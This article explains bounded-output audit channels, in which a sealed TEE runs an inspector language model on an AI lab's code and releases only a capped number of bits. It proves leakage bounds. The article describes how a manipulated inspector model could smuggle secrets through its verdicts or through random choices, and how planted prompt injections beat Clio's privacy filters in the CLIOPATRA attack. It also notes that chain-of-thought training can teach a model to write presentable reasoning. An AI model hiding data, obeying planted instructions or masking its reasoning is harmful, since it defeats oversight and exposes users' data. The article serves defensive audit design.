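# Bounded-output audit channels: capping what a computation inside an AI lab can tell an auditor

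## Why an auditor might be allowed only one bit

A bounded-output audit channel lets an outside auditor check facts about an AI developer (the lab) without seeing the lab's secrets. A program runs on the lab's code, models or logs inside a sealed computer and releases only one value from a short list both sides agreed on beforehand. In the narrowest version, the list is just yes and no, so each run releases a single bit. The idea is recent and still a proposal, though a few prototypes exist.

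Suppose an auditor wants to check every week whether a lab trains its model on the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. That text is useful evidence about what the model is doing. But if the lab rewards or penalises the model for what appears there, the model may learn to write presentable reasoning without changing its behaviour, and the evidence loses its value. METR (2026), an outside evaluator of AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and counted OpenAI's restraint about such training among its reasons for thinking that catastrophic misalignment would be noticed. It therefore matters whether the restraint is real and whether it lasts. The auditor could check this in the training code, but in this example the lab will not show it.

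At present, outside evaluators mostly have to ask the lab for information. For the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw chain of thought, a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire. The list of what OpenAI provided does not include training code. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of that review, but it warns the public against relying on the exercise as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers the year before, when replies to an "assurance checklist" raised its confidence in its GPT-5 results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

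Evaluators do sometimes get more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. But an evaluator can't establish what the training run rewarded even by reading all of a model's reasoning. They still have to rely on what the lab tells them, which can be wrong even if nobody lies, since whoever fills in the form may not know what a training team changed last month.

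A lab has reason to hesitate before giving an auditor a login, because a malicious auditor or someone with a stolen password could leak its code, weights and logs. The training code contains the lab's methods, and the logs hold other people's conversations. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, may be the most valuable file the lab owns. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) say the risk of leaking weights or architecture is the biggest reason labs restrict access, and that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be sensitive. (They write for Tinfoil, a company that sells secure computing for such audits, so they have an interest in the problem.)

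The auditor fears a false answer. The lab may show code that it doesn't actually use, or a reassuring result may come from a program that the lab quietly altered. The auditor may also have secrets, because a lab that knows the exact test can prepare for it. Nuclear inspectors face a similar standoff.

### The box, the inspector model and the filter

The proposal puts a box between the two sides, a sealed computing environment that takes in the material under audit and outputs only the agreed answer. Inside the box, a language model called the inspector model reads the week's training code, configuration files and run logs and reaches a verdict. The job needs a language model because the question is about what the code does. A keyword search can't settle whether a reward function several files deep takes the chain of thought as an input.

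The output filter comes last. It is a short piece of ordinary deterministic code that compares the verdict with the fixed list and releases it only if it matches an entry. In a strict one-bit version, the filter must convert everything else, including crashes and rambling, into one of the two permitted values, because an error message would be a third possible output. The output alphabet is the set of all distinct things the auditor could observe in one period. The cap is the base-2 logarithm of the alphabet's size, which is the most bits that can leave in that period. An alphabet of two values gives a cap of one bit, and an alphabet of four gives two bits. Before any run, the lab and the auditor both sign a plan that specifies the program, the questions and the output format.

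The cap appeals to labs because it does not depend on the inspector model behaving well. The model may be incompetent, or someone may have planted instructions for it in a code comment or trained it in advance to smuggle data out. It could then give the wrong yes-or-no answer, which is bad for the audit, but it could not print the training code. A lab's security team can read a short filter line by line and check every case, which nobody can do with a large language model.

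### What the hardware contributes

A computer in a locked room would serve as a box if both sides trusted whoever held the key. Recent designs instead use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a chip whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how TEEs work. In a common design, the chip encrypts data before sending it from the processor to the separate memory chips, using a key that no software can reach, so an administrator who inspects the memory finds only ciphertext. At startup, the chip also computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the program changes. The accumulated result is called the measurement.

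To show a remote party exactly which program is running, the chip puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer. This signed report is called an attestation. The auditor first sends a fresh random number that the report must contain, so that the lab cannot reuse an old report. The auditor then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the program in the plan. The lab makes the same comparison before it lets any data in.

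An attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is any good. Gloria Z points out that a program which sends all its data to another server destroys confidentiality without breaking the chip's encryption. A TEE is therefore no substitute for an output filter. It gives the lab evidence that the filter running inside it is the one the lab reviewed, and it gives the auditor the same evidence about the inspector model.

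Those grounds depend on the measurement covering everything that can change the program's behaviour. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that compromised privacy in a TEE system for processing private messages. Meta has since patched them, but the reviewers warn that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. If an audit box kept its list of permitted outputs in an unmeasured settings file, someone could change the list without changing the attested measurement. Attestation also still requires trusting the manufacturer, because whoever controls its signing keys can in principle produce valid attestations for programs that never ran.

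Speed is a smaller obstacle than model size. McCann-Sayles and Verma report tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, which ran a model of about 744 billion parameters on eight Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode while tools copied out the model's internal activations. The overhead was 33 to 38 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes current systems as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. This is a problem for audits that run the lab's own frontier model in the box, but reading a week of training code takes only the inspector model, which can be much smaller.

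### Hiding the inputs leaves the output open

Cryptographers have long had tools for people who do not trust each other. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result from private inputs without showing those inputs to one another. In the standard example, two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing how much money they have. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince others that a statement about its secret data is true without revealing anything else.

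Both techniques require the question to be written as an exact computation. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, argues that many audit questions, such as whether a codebase implements the algorithm in a given paper, can't be written this way because answering them takes reading and judgement. Even when a question can be, both techniques become slow as the computation grows. Proving that a particular model produced a particular output has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than producing the output, although *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the gap as closing over the last two years.

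Even if these techniques added no overhead, the lab would still have a problem, because they keep the inputs secret except for whatever the agreed output reveals. If two people use a secure protocol to compute their average salary, each can double the result and subtract their own salary to learn the other's, even when the protocol works perfectly.

Repetition has the same effect more slowly. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) set up the millionaires' problem in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, with fortunes written as 32-bit integers and only two approved outputs, "first" and "second". Each side learns very little from one run. But if one side may repeat the comparison with any number it likes, each answer can halve the range in which the other fortune lies, and 32 runs are enough to find it exactly. Someone therefore has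 to decide how much output to allow, and over what period, whichever technique hides the inputs. An output filter could enforce that limit at the end of a cryptographic protocol just as well as at the end of a TEE.

### From a trusted model to a weekly bit

Shumailov and colleagues described most of the components of such a channel in January 2025. They proposed that a capable language model could replace the trusted third party that two people need when they don't trust each other. The two sides agree on the model, the prompt and the limits on input and output. In one example, the model can answer only with a number from 1 to 10, which caps the output at about 3.3 bits. They acknowledge that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography, and that the scheme relies on the model being trustworthy, among other things.

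*Attestable Audits* followed in June 2025 with a protocol in which auditors and model providers load models, audit code and datasets into TEEs, run benchmarks and publish the attested results in a public registry. The protocol protects the model and the test data, but the scores are meant to be public, so there is no reason to limit them.

Rowstron, who works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, calculated a limit on the output in April 2026. In that design, the inspector model (which the paper calls the "Auditor") may return only true, false, unsure or error, and the lab sets a budget of questions. Four possible answers carry at most two bits per question, so a budget of 40 questions caps a session at about 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key, let alone a set of weights.

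*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* uses similar components for a lab that monitors its customers' conversations for safety. The lab and customer sign a plan, an open-source model carries it out inside an attested TEE, and both must sign again to change the scope. In the weekly-bit scheme, the lab is the one being monitored. An evaluator first spends time inside the lab with access to its data and part of its codebase, decides which question should be answered regularly, and sets up a pipeline in a TEE to answer it. After the evaluator leaves, the pipeline keeps reading new material and releases, say, one bit a week. The evaluator returns from time to time to check that the pipeline is still connected to the systems the lab actually uses, and to look for new questions.

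The visits are important because someone who received only the bit would have little reason to believe that the box was reading the right code. Establishing that finding took a person with much wider access, and the bit extends it between visits with little effort.

### The argument for the cap

Why should a lab agree to any of this? The case rests on four premises:

1. The output filter is the only way for information about the lab's data to leave the box.
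2. Lab and auditor fix the output alphabet before the run, and nothing inside the box can enlarge it.
3. Someone counts the total over time and closes the channel when it reaches an agreed limit.
4. A total that small can do the lab little harm.

If all of these conditions hold, the lab can run almost any inspection program inside the box, even one from an auditor it distrusts, and still cap the damage.

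Whether the filter is the only way out is an engineering question. A side channel is any way for information to leave other than through the content of the agreed output. For example, if the answer arrives at 9:00 when a secret has one value and at 9:07 when it has another, an auditor who can observe the time can learn more than the bit was meant to carry, even if the output alphabet is fixed.

The total number of bits released must include the answers to every question and every recipient. One bit a week comes to 52 bits a year, and ten one-bit questions a week come to 520. Two auditors who compare notes can combine the bits each receives. These totals are still far too small to steal a model's weights. At eight bits per parameter, a model with 744 billion parameters comes to about six trillion bits, and copying it at one bit a week would take over a hundred billion years.

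The premise about harm is the most doubtful of the four. It is convincing for secrets that are long and useless in fragments, such as model weights, but some valuable secrets are short. A competitor might pay a great deal to learn whether a lab has adopted a particular training technique, and one bit is enough to reveal that. A one-bit channel can't be narrowed without closing it, so protection has to come from controlling which questions the auditor may ask.

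The four premises address only the lab's fear, not the auditor's, so a channel can meet all of them and still deliver a false answer each week. Attestation makes it hard for the lab to swap the program if the hardware is sound, but the lab still chooses what the program reads and could give it last month's code instead of the current code.

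## The output filter in two published designs

An output filter is a function. Its input can be anything the program before it hands over: a one-word verdict, an essay, a block of source code, or nothing at all because the program crashed. Its output is always one entry from the output alphabet. Suppose the weekly question is "Did any training run this week reward or penalise the chain of thought?" The whole filter could then look like this:

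```
ALLOWED = ["no", "yes"]
DEFAULT = "yes"
function output_filter(verdict):
    if verdict equals an entry of ALLOWED: return that entry
    otherwise: return DEFAULT
```

For an alphabet A and a default value d in A, the filter is f(x) = x if x is in A, and f(x) = d otherwise. Because f maps every possible input to a member of A, the number of possible outputs is the size of A.

If the filter releases the model's own text, that text must match an allowed entry exactly. If the filter ignored capitalization, "Yes", "yEs" and "YES" would all pass as different messages. "Yes" can be capitalized in eight ways and "no" in four, so the alphabet would grow from two entries to twelve and the cap from one bit to about 3.6. A filter can accept inexact matches if it discards the model's text and returns its own copy of the entry.

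The best default entry depends on who gains from a failure. If the default were "no", the lab could get a clean result by making the program crash, perhaps with a file too large for it to read. If the default is "yes", a crash looks like an alarm, so the lab has a reason to keep the pipeline working, but ordinary bugs cause false alarms. The cap is one bit in both cases.

The inspector model must also be unable to change the filter. If the model can run code and the filter runs in the same process, a manipulated model might change the list before submitting its verdict. Shumailov and colleagues suggest enforcing output rules with explicit procedures in separate TEEs, so that someone who took control of the model would not also control the filter.

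### Rowstron's four answers

Rowstron's design is for a session of questions, not a weekly report. A language model on the auditor's side breaks a broad request into questions that each have a one-word answer, and it chooses each new question after seeing the previous answer.

The lab opens the session by signing a ticket that contains a one-time random number, the time, the lab's public key and two limits. The limits set how many questions the auditor may ask (for example 40) and how many requests the inspector model may make to the lab's files for each question (for example 50). The lab then starts the box, checks its attestation and gives it the ticket. The box replies with a second attestation that includes the ticket, so the auditor can see which limits apply. The program inside the box keeps both counts and its source code is public, so neither side has to trust the other to count correctly.

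The files stay on the lab's own machine until the inspector model asks for them. Before the first question, the lab hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. The model has three tools for listing the files, reading one, and searching them all. Whenever a file arrives, the box hashes it again and stops the audit with an error if the result doesn't match the list. The lab therefore can't rewrite a file during the audit after guessing from the model's requests what the auditor wants to know, though it could have doctored the file before the session began.

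The filter is a hardcoded check on every answer that goes back to the auditor. It passes only "true", "false", "unsure" and "error", always in lower case. Rowstron added it because the auditor writes the questions, and a question can instruct the model to do something else, such as quote the file it has just read. If the model obeyed, the quotation would fail the check. The auditor also never receives an explanation of an answer.

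Two of the four values, "unsure" and "error", describe how the check went more than they describe the code. A cautious lab could ask for both to become "false", which would halve the cap from about 80 bits a session to 40. But the auditor couldn't then tell a negative finding from a check that broke down, so the extra bit per question is probably worth allowing. Besides these values, the auditor receives a signature with each answer and an encrypted log at the end.

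Of the two limits in the ticket, only the number of questions affects the cap, although Rowstron presents both as ways to restrict what the auditor can learn. The cap would be the same whether the model read five files per question or five thousand. The limit on requests restricts how much of the lab's data enters the box.

Rowstron describes a local mode, in which a small open-weight model runs inside the TEE, and a remote mode, in which the program in the TEE sends the text it has read to a frontier model elsewhere. The evaluation used the remote mode with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because frontier models give better answers. The four-word list still limits what the auditor receives in that mode, but the lab's files go to the company that runs the model without passing through the output filter or any comparable cap. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects hardware-protected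 model services to remove the need for it. Until they do, an AI lab using the remote mode would have to send its training code to a company that may well be a competitor, or use its own model and so write the verdicts on itself. For the weekly check, the inspector model therefore has to run inside the TEE.

Rowstron's prototype also had no real TEE. The test machine's processor did not support one, so Rowstron emulated the TEE and its attestation. The prototype therefore shows that the protocol works as software but does not test the isolation. It also showed, in a small way, why reviewers should read the code as well as the description. An early draft of the paper described the limit on questions before anyone had implemented it, and the system found the omission when Rowstron had it audit its own codebase.

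### The signed plan in *Auditor in a box*

*Auditor in a box* gives a longer account of the protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring*, with a public prototype, and also proposes a weekly audit bit. In this protocol, the lab and the auditor agree on the whole computation before any data go in, whereas in Rowstron's design the lab sets a budget and the auditor decides what to ask during the session.

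The plan is an ordered list of steps. Each step is either a piece of Python code, which both sides sign word for word, or a call to a language model. For a model call, the plan names an open model and a "constitution", a set of written rules the step must satisfy. The steps fall into three stages. The input stage checks whether a request is allowed, the query stage carries it out, and the output stage decides what to release. Both sides sign the order of the steps as well as their content, so neither can later move a check to a place where it does nothing.

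*Auditor in a box* compares negotiating such a document to drafting a contract, where one side writes a version and the other edits it. A prompt is harder to negotiate than a contract clause in one respect, because both sides need some idea of how a model will apply it to data they haven't seen. The prototype therefore includes tools that estimate how often a prompt would raise false alarms or miss real cases.

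The roles in the worked example differ from those in an audit, because the secret belongs to a user and a fictional AI company called OpenBrain receives the answer. The user uploads a batch of chats, and OpenBrain may ask one question, which is what percentage of them are about work and what percentage are personal. The box checks that the question follows the agreed rules, a model classifies the chats, and the box adds up the results and releases only the counts. The rules forbid personal details and raw text and set a minimum group size of three.

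A count can carry more information than a yes or no. If OpenBrain knows that the batch holds 100 chats, the number of work chats can be anything from 0 to 100, so there are 101 possible results and the cap is about 6.7 bits. The minimum group size barely lowers it. The addition may be correct, but a language model supplies the labels, and a manipulated model could label just enough chats as "work" to reach any chosen number. If someone had arranged in advance that 37 meant "this user has mentioned a certain illness", a count of 37 would pass every privacy rule in the plan. Asking only whether most of the chats are about work would lower the cap to one bit.

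The post also sketches a more flexible plan, in which OpenBrain submits its own monitoring prompt. The first step compares the prompt with a published policy and returns "valid" or "invalid". If the prompt is valid, an open model applies it to the chats. A pattern scan then looks for personal data and enforces a minimum group size, and a last check compares the result with the policy before OpenBrain sees it. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring* promises that the box never evaluates out-of-scope queries, but that depends on the first comparison. Deciding what a prompt really means takes judgement, and a cleverly worded one might get through.

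*Auditor in a box* suggests a much stricter limit for audits of a lab, a one-bit output. This is the only part of the design for which the post claims a worst-case bound.

The prototype runs example plans from start to finish on real confidential hardware rented from Tinfoil. It isn't secure yet, because any visitor can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. Nobody with a real interest in breaking it has tried. The prototype keeps a permanent log of events, including the verdict at each stage and, after a successful appeal, a few words of explanation from a language model.

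An auditor who can read that log has a second source of output. Suppose a run has three stages, each stage logs a pass or a fail, and a failure ends the run. The auditor can observe five outcomes: a failure at the first, second or third stage, or a complete run that ends in "yes" or "no". The cap is therefore about 2.3 bits, though the filter releases only one. To keep the cap at one bit, the lab would have to hide the stage verdicts from the auditor or make them the same in every run.

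### Filters for form and filters for content

The filters in these two designs do quite different jobs. Rowstron's filter checks only the form of an answer, by testing whether it is one of four permitted words. The pattern scan, minimum group size and policy check in *Auditor in a box* apply to content, and are meant to detect whether a release would reveal something it shouldn't.

A content filter can block only what it detects. A scan for email addresses will catch an address in the usual format, but it may miss the same address spelled out in words or hidden in the first letters of a paragraph. Such a filter still accepts an enormous number of texts. A message of 100 lower-case letters can carry about 470 bits, and if a scan rejected 99.9 per cent of all such messages, one of the remaining messages could still carry about 460. So if someone manipulates the inspector model, the content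 filter gives the lab no useful upper limit on how much the model's output can reveal. A form filter does give a limit, because it accepts only "yes" or "no" and doesn't depend on detecting secrets.

There is good evidence that manipulation of this kind works against layered content filters. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its chatbot without exposing individual chats. Clio tells a model to leave out personal details, groups similar chats, drops small groups, has another model summarise each remaining group, and has a further model check whether the summary reveals private information. The attackers could add their own chats and read the published summaries. Instructions planted in these chats manipulated Clio's models, which let the attackers extract the medical history from up to 65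 per cent of the chats they targeted, with nearly 100 per cent precision. The model meant to catch privacy failures missed major leaks.

These were synthetic medical chats, and most tests used a pool of only about 1,000. In a pool of 100,000, with Claude models running the system, the attack succeeded on about 2 per cent of its targets, and its answers in those cases were all correct. Anthropic has reported that outside testers could not identify any users in a pilot of the real system. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations to expose someone. People could reasonably disagree about how much a 2 per cent success rate matters for ordinary usage statistics. But a lab deciding whether to let an adversary's program read its training code needs a limit that holds in the worst case, and none of Clio's layers provides one.

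Clio's summaries are free text, with a short title and two sentences, which is more than enough to contain a secret. If the only output had been a single yes or no, the same manipulation could have extracted at most one bit per run. That would still have been useful to the attackers, because each synthetic patient had one of 47 diseases, and six yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 47.

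Content filters are still useful in front of a form filter. They catch honest mistakes, such as a model including a customer's name in a summary, and can stop an answer that looks permitted from revealing something sensitive. The form filter should come last because if the auditor sees that a content filter rejected a result, "rejected" becomes an additional possible output. A form filter at the end replaces the rejection with the default value.

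A strict format can still allow many different outputs. Shumailov and colleagues propose writing output rules as regular languages, which are patterns that a simple program can check one character at a time. "A whole number from 1 to 10" is such a pattern, and ten strings match it if the filter allows no leading zeros. "One or more digits" is another, but it has no upper limit, so a model could encode an entire source file as one very long number. The lab therefore has to count how many different outputs the pattern permits before signing.

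Some audits need far more possible outputs than a short list can hold. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving evaluators signals from a model's internal computations, with a "governed egress pipeline" to limit how much they can extract. A cap on a channel carrying such detailed measurements would have to be much larger, so the lab would depend more on judgements about content.

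### What determinism adds

The bound doesn't require these filters to be deterministic (always giving the same output for the same input), although descriptions of them usually stress that property. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), a thesis on measuring leaks in software, includes a proof that a program's leakage is at most the logarithm of the number of its possible outputs. The same limit applies to a filter that makes random choices. Even a language model could serve as the last step, provided that something forced its answer to be one of two values. Conversely, determinism alone gives no useful bound. A pattern scan for email addresses is deterministic, but it would let through an entire novel that contained no addresses.

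A short deterministic filter has the practical advantage of being easy to review, which matters because review is slow. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test in which a benchmark's developers evaluated a company's frontier-class model inside protected hardware, with safeguards for both the benchmark and the company's trade secrets. The time people needed for legal agreements and code review had replaced computing power as the main bottleneck.

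If the lab keeps a copy of the verdict that went into the filter, it can also run the filter again and compare the result with what the auditor received. A mismatch means that something went wrong. If the filter made random choices, a mismatch might be due to chance, and the lab could not prove otherwise.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with data hidden in the random choices behind ordinary model traffic. Two identical runs of a language model can produce different text, partly because the model picks words at random and partly because of small rounding differences in the arithmetic. Someone who controls the random choices can encode stolen data in text that looks normal.

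The same thing could happen on a tiny scale in an audit. If the filter tossed a coin in weeks when the inspector model was unsure, anyone who controlled the coin could use it to signal whether the lab had adopted some valuable training technique, and nobody could tell the signal from luck. The output would still be capped at one bit, but it would no longer be an answer to the auditor's question.

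A deterministic filter closes that gap only at the last step, because it passes on whatever permitted word the inspector model produces. A reader's comment on *Auditor in a box* raises this problem for models whose weights are not public. Such a model could report a violation whenever the lab uses technique X and report no violation otherwise. The commenter thinks this may be acceptable, since only a few bits leak in the worst case, but suggests a way to make it harder. Five companies in five countries would each supply a model, and a gate consisting of a few lines of deterministic code would release only the majority verdict, so at least three of the models would have to collude. The gate would not change the cap, but it would make it much harder for any one supplier to control the verdict.

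The lab could also make the inspector model easier to check by fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer derives its random choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes such a method, in which a verifier reconstructs the sampling from a known seed and measures how far the actual output departs from what the model should have produced. Rounding differences would prevent a perfect match, but there would be much less room for a hidden message.

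Determinism also matters when the developers build the program from source code. The lab's reviewers read the source code, but attestation gives them the fingerprint of the finished program. If the same source always produces exactly the same program, the lab can build it independently and compare fingerprints. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing the services that route requests to language models, includes a lemma about this. It assumes a deterministic build, sound hashes and signatures, and trustworthy hardware. Under those conditions, a client that has reviewed the source and accepts only the matching fingerprint will send its data only to the program it reviewed.

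This comparison isn't possible for Confidential Space, the operating system used in the *Double Blind Evals* test. Its source code is open, but each build takes private signing keys as an input, so an outsider can't reproduce it exactly. Reviewers have to rely on published fingerprints and an external check of the build process.

Reviewers also have to check much more than the filter. Rowstron stripped the software in the box down to what the program needed, with no command shell and no tool for installing anything else, and it still took up 86.3 megabytes. A reviewer can check the four-word filter in a few minutes, but it takes much longer to establish that nothing else in that software can send data around the filter.

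## The worst-case bound on leakage

Even if the reviewers finish that work and establish that information can leave the box only through the output filter, the lab still has to ask how much the permitted outputs could reveal if everything inside the box worked against it. The lab can find the limit by counting the possible outputs.

Suppose the lab's files contain a four-digit door code, and all 10,000 codes are equally likely. An outsider with one guess is right with probability 1/10,000. If the box releases "yes" or "no" to that outsider, the guess can depend only on which word arrives, so any strategy consists of one code to try after "yes" and one to try after "no". The strategy can succeed only if the real code is one of these two, and the probability of that is at most 2/10,000, however the program in the box selects the word.

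The same steps work for any secret and any output alphabet:

1. Let p be the auditor's chance of guessing the secret before seeing an output. A sensible auditor guesses the likeliest value, so no value has a probability above p.
2. If the alphabet has N entries, a strategy is a list of N guesses, one for each entry.
3. The strategy can succeed only if the secret is on that list.
4. Each guess on the list matches the secret with probability at most p, so the chance that any of them does is at most N × p.

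An output of b bits can multiply an auditor's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2ᵇ. One bit can at most double the chance, and ten bits can multiply it by at most 1,024. The output has 2ᵇ possible values, so the auditor's strategy amounts to a list of at most 2ᵇ guesses, one for each value. The secret is at most 2ᵇ times as likely to be on that list as to match the best single guess. An auditor who guesses partly at random is choosing at random among such lists, so the same limit applies. No smaller limit holds for every program. For example, a program that reports whether a random four-digit door code is even outputs one bit and doubles the chance of guessing the code, from 1/10,000 to 1/5,000.

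### What "worst case" covers

These steps don't depend on the program in the box. The bound therefore holds even if the inspector model is faulty or malicious, or if the auditor wrote the program and knows exactly how it turns data into outputs. This is true for any data, so the lab doesn't need a statistical model of its own code and logs to use the bound.

The value of p depends on what the auditor already knows. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making cryptographic keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, proves the same limit for an attacker with any kind of side information. The cap therefore limits only what the channel adds to the auditor's knowledge, which may already be considerable. If the auditor already has 200 bits of a random 256-bit key, p is 2⁻⁵⁶, and 56 more bits are enough to complete it.

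Many secrets are safe only because finding them takes too much computing. Anyone with unlimited time could work out a private key from the matching public key, so for such a person p is already 1 and the limit rules nothing out. A second argument covers attackers with realistic computers. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same skill and equipment, but only Ann receives the output. Ben picks an entry of the alphabet at random and does what Ann would do if she received it. He picks the true output with probability 1/N, and in that case he does as well as she does. Ann therefore succeeds at most N times as often as Ben, who needs no more computing power than she does. If an attack had only a tiny chance of success without the output, one bit can at most double that chance.

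The limit applies to the average over all outputs, and a single rare output can reveal a great deal. A program might release "yes" if the door code is 4821 and "no" otherwise. A "yes" reveals the code but comes up only once in 10,000 cases. A "no" rules out one code and leaves 9,999. The overall chance of a correct guess is again 2/10,000, double what it was without the output. In general, an output that had probability q of appearing can multiply the chance that any guess is right by at most 1/q, so only unlikely outputs can be very revealing. A result in *Fuzzy Extractors* implies that a one-bit output makes the auditor's best guess more than 2,000 times as likely to be right at most one time in 1,000.

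### Why Shannon's measure is not enough

People usually count bits of information with a different measure, mutual information, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. It is the average number of bits by which an output reduces uncertainty about the input. Rowstron states the 80-bit limit in this measure. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that such an average suits an engineer who uses a channel many times, but not a secret that an adversary attacks after seeing one or a few outputs.

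Mutual information, Shannon's measure, can rate a program that regularly reveals an entire key as leaking slightly less than one that never does. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) retells an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which two programs process a random 256-bit key. Program A prints the whole key if the last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints the number 1. Program B always prints the first 33 bits, which leaves 223 bits unknown, so a guess at the key has practically no chance. Yet the mutual information is about 32.2 bits for program A and 33 bits for program B.

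Smith proposed measuring guessing directly. The min-entropy of a secret is the negative base-2 logarithm of p, so a random 256-bit key has a min-entropy of 256 bits. Min-entropy leakage is how much an output lowers this figure on average, where we average the chance of a correct guess before taking the logarithm. The leakage is about 253 bits for program A and 33 for program B, which matches common sense. The counting proof shows that min-entropy leakage never exceeds the cap, the base-2 logarithm of N.

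The difference matters for Rowstron's figure of 80 bits. A guarantee only that mutual information is at most 80 bits would permit a program that releases the whole 256-bit key with probability 5/16, since 5/16 of 256 is 80. No lab would accept a nearly one-in-three chance of losing the key. Rowstron's design rules this out because such a program needs more than 2²⁵⁶ different outputs, and 40 one-word answers allow far fewer. The 80-bit figure is correct, even in the stronger sense of guessing, because the design limits the number of possible answers. Issa and colleagues prove that the largest possible gain in guessing, measured in bits, is never below the mutual information and can exceed any fixed multiple of it.

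For a program whose behaviour is fully known, they also give an exact formula. The worst-case leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of a sum that includes, for each output, the highest probability with which any possible data would produce it. Each of these N probabilities is at most 1, so the leakage is at most log₂ N, the same cap as before. If a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly three times in four and wrongly otherwise, the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so seeing the output multiplies the chance of guessing correctly by at most 1.5, a leakage of about 0.58 bits.

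At one bit a week, adding such noise to stretch the lab's budget seems a poor choice. Only noise added by the filter would count, because a hostile program could leave out its own, and the lab would then lose the checks that a deterministic filter allows. The auditor would also receive a wrong answer one week in four.

### Attackers with other aims

An auditor who wants to harm the lab may only need to learn part of a secret, get close to its value, or guess it within a few tries. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced g-leakage to cover such cases. The g stands for a gain function, a table of what each possible guess would be worth to the attacker for each possible value of the secret. The g-leakage is again the logarithm of a ratio, here the attacker's best expected gain with the output divided by the best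 expected gain without it.

A result nicknamed the "miracle theorem" shows that no gain function can produce more leakage than the worst case for plain guessing, so the same cap applies to all of them. The argument about Ann and Ben shows why. When Ben picks the true output, he gains whatever Ann gains, so his expected gain is at least 1/N of hers. For instance, if the outsider gets three tries at the door code, the chance of guessing it is 3/10,000 without an output and at most 6/10,000 with a one-bit output.

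Maximal leakage, which Issa and colleagues propose, makes even fewer assumptions. The attacker may be after anything connected with the data, even if the data give only partial evidence of it, and the lab need not know what it is. Maximal leakage is the largest factor, expressed in bits, by which the output can improve the chance of guessing any such target. It stays the same if the attacker picks the target after seeing the output, or if the attacker may make several guesses and the comparison allows equally many without the output.

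The bound also covers facts that are not in the box but can be inferred from what is. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, uses an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from the average height of Lithuanian women. Similarly, someone who knows how a lab's training code relates to a partner's unreleased chip might work out the chip's specifications from the code. The paper proves that the capacity of the original channel limits this indirect leakage too, whatever connections people discover later. This is useful to a lab because it can hardly list everything its code might reveal.

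One condition of the doubling rule is that gains are never negative. Suppose a competitor thinks it equally likely that the lab does or doesn't use a certain training method. Copying the method would earn the competitor $1 million if the lab uses it and lose $1 million if the lab doesn't, and doing nothing costs nothing. Without any output, the competitor's expected profit is zero whether or not it copies the method. With one truthful bit about whether the lab uses the method, the competitor copies it only when that is profitable, for an expected profit of $500,000. No multiple of zero is $500,000, so the rule fails for profits. It still holds for the competitor's chance of being right, which rises from one half to certainty.

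Ratios can also mislead when all the gains are positive. Alvim and colleagues describe a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user out of 1,000, each with a random 10-bit password. For an attacker who wants the entire list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still nothing. For an attacker who would be happy with any one password, it rises from 1/1,024 to certainty. The leakage is ten bits in both cases. (The output names the user as well, so its alphabet has about a million entries and the cap is about 20 bits. The cap can overstate the leakage, but never understates it.)

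A lab should therefore look at the chance of a correct guess after the output, and use the factor to calculate it. Issa and colleagues also show that an output with N possible values can raise that chance by at most 1 − 1/N, which is 50 percentage points for one bit and 75 for two. A 50-point increase is enough to turn a guess between two equally likely answers into certainty, so the cap can't protect a secret that fits in one bit.

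### Adding up weeks, boxes and auditors

The limit calculated for a single output also covers a series of weekly answers, because the whole series counts as one large output. It holds even if the auditor uses each answer to choose the next question, which is much more effective than using a list fixed in advance.

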